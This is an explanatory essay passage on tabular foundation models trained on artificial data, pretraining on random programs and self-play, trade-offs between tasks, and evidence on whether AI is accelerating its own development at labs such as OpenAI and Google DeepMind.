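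Several of the best models have trained only on artificial tables. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, describe a generator that works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random network of causes and effects, and assign the table's columns to points in it.
2. Use random functions, such as small neural networks or decision trees, to compute each point's values from those of its causes.
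3. Add imperfections such as noise, rounding and missing values.
4. Discard the table and draw another if simple decision trees cannot reliably beat a constant guess.

The generator is a prior over problems in explicit form, and training teaches the model to approximate the best predictions under that prior.

This prior works well for real data. The largest Kumo Tabular model ranks first on eight benchmarks. It never trained on a table with more than 100 columns, yet it beats a model built for Raman spectra (measurements of how materials scatter light) on tables with a median of 1,836 columns. Amazon's *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that ranks first on real problems with more than ten classes, although it trained only on artificial problems with at most ten. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untuned model beat a rival whose developers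 had tuned it on real data.

Foundation models often lead one another by narrow margins. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, Kumo Tabular wins only 49% of its comparisons with its closest rival, LimiX-2. But the best tuned tree models and neural networks are more than 300 rating points behind every version of Kumo Tabular, which corresponds to losing about 85% of comparisons.

*Beyond IID* (2026) used 142 datasets to find where such models fail. In some, the test cases came from groups that were absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Trees and networks trained separately on each dataset beat the three foundation models on these problems and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. The finding about large tables comes from only one foundation model, because the benchmark substituted a standard method's scores for the other two models' results. By November 2026 Kumo Tabular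 led the benchmark overall, but it still had its lowest ranks on grouped data and very large tables. Its training had included neither, and the guarantees for meta-learning do not cover such a change of source.

People still have to improve the prior. *TabAbax* (2026) cites a study by Biloš and colleagues in which models of different designs reached similar accuracy. According to the study, the remaining room for improvement is in the artificial tables and in the part of the model that reads rows and columns.

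### Data with no pattern

Researchers often remove hopeless problems before training or testing, so success on benchmarks shows less about the full range of real problems than it seems to. Kumo Tabular's generator discards unpredictable tables before training. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,030 datasets after dropping 817 on which none of four test models scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Some of those were too easy, some were too hard, and some had the wrong column as their target. On the remaining datasets, no family dominated among trees, neural networks and an early foundation model. Neither result shows what share of the tables people collect has a learnable pattern.

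Goldblum and colleagues prove that a model that takes K bits to describe can almost never compress truly random labels by much more than K bits. A 10,000-bit model can therefore compress a million random yes/no labels by only about 1%, even if it was trained on those labels.

### Training on random programs

A generator of tables still reflects what its designers know about tables. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used a data source with far less knowledge built in. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, fed some of the output through further random networks, and trained a model to predict the resulting strings.

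Without further training, the model predicted English, German and computer code better than a standard statistical method that looks at up to five preceding characters. It did worse than that method on most of a set of simple artificial tests. In one test, six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need only half a bit per character, but the model did not learn the rule.

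Bloem also trained the model further on Wikipedia and on the code of the Linux operating system. The model reached a given level of performance about a million examples sooner than an identical network that started from random parameters, but both ended at a similar level. Its earlier training had used 20 million artificial examples, so this approach reduces total training only if people reuse the model for many tasks.

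Like the universal prior, this approach avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that a computation produced the data. Such data tend to share certain patterns. In Bloem's example, a character that is frequent early in a string will probably be frequent later too.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let the source of data improve as well. Two networks start with random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and the other, the learner, learns to predict what the programs print. The generator earns a reward for output that moves the learner further in the direction of its recent learning. A reward for unpredictable output would fail, because a program could earn it by printing random bytes.

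Neither network trains on any natural data. As the computation C grows, the learner's loss on real text, images, speech and music still falls along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

where E is the loss that more computation would not remove. For text, α is 0.123, so ten times as much computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about a quarter. Published values of α for training on real text are between 0.048 and 0.099. The similarity is encouraging, but E can be much higher for a model that has never seen a real sentence. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world can come only from contact with it.

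They also trained a learner on programs drawn from a fixed prior that, like the universal prior, favours short ones, and it improved much more slowly. Among 164 million programs from that prior, none printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, while the self-play generator had found all four types by round 512. In practice, a learner with limited computation therefore needs help finding useful programs, even when its prior includes every program.

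Strings from random grammars, a more specialized source with the nested structure of language, gave lower loss than self-play on text and code but higher loss on images, music and speech. This agrees with Ebtekar and colleagues' point that general induction can fall far behind a specialized method with useful background information.

Of these experiments, self-play comes closest to general self-improvement, since the system makes its own training problems and gets better at several kinds it has never seen. But Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several, and used results on web text and DNA to choose training settings. Their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some of the gains may also come from learning very simple patterns. On the DNA data, a predictor can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 just by learning that only eight of the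 256 possible byte values occur. Such patterns do not explain how the learner could also reverse new strings almost perfectly after seeing enough examples.

### When tasks compete

Liao, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and two equally common tasks have losses θ² and (θ − 2)². The best compromise is θ = 1, with a loss of 1 on each task, while two specialists would have no loss. But the argument assumes that no setting is best for both tasks. A model with a second parameter could use one parameter for each task and match both specialists.

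They also argue that a system that sends each input to a specialist needs far fewer examples than a single model. However, their comparison removes irrelevant dimensions from the specialists' inputs but not from the single model's, so the advantage could come from this simplification rather than from the division of labour. Even if it comes from the division of labour, Goldfeder and colleagues' exception for internal specialists applies here too.

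Training a model for some problems can make it worse at others, but the effect varies with model size. The third stage of Kumo Tabular's training, which used tables of up to 60,000 rows, lowered the small model's score on 36 classification datasets, while it helped the largest model mainly with large tables. Increasing model size helped much more broadly. The medium model beat the small one on 34 of the same 36 datasets, and average performance rose with size on all eight benchmarks. This pattern would be very unlikely if gains on some real problems always came with equal losses on others. However, the larger models used more computation, so the results don't show that they would beat a specialist model with the same computing budget.

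### How broad the recent gains are

The most capable AI systems now improve in many fields at once. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, led on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tested, including those for software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so performance on paid work is a useful check on these results.

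*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This sixteenfold rise in about a year is strong evidence that finite systems have not yet reached a limit where progress on useful work has to stop. But an average can hide narrow gains. If the projects were split evenly among ten fields, a system could reach 40% by completing every project in four fields and none in the other six. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver remotely. A higher score shows that a model is better than its predecessors, but not whether people or AI improved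 it.

### AI's part in the gains

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. This loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any further training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation and data, would suggest a slowdown.

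The record is good evidence of a speedup, but it covers one kind of text and does not identify the cause. More computation, better data, human ideas and research by AI would all lower the same number. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. That forecast does not explain the fall so far.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computation and organizational investment.

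The report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a visible acceleration in progress. Bottlenecks may be one reason. By the earlier formula, if writing code were a fifth of the work, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole by only 25%. AI may still have contributed, though, because progress might have slowed without it.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark and the October report may refer to different periods, or to different things, since AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. A direct test would give two similar teams the same computers and time, let only one use AI, and compare the models they built on a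 fixed, varied set of tasks.
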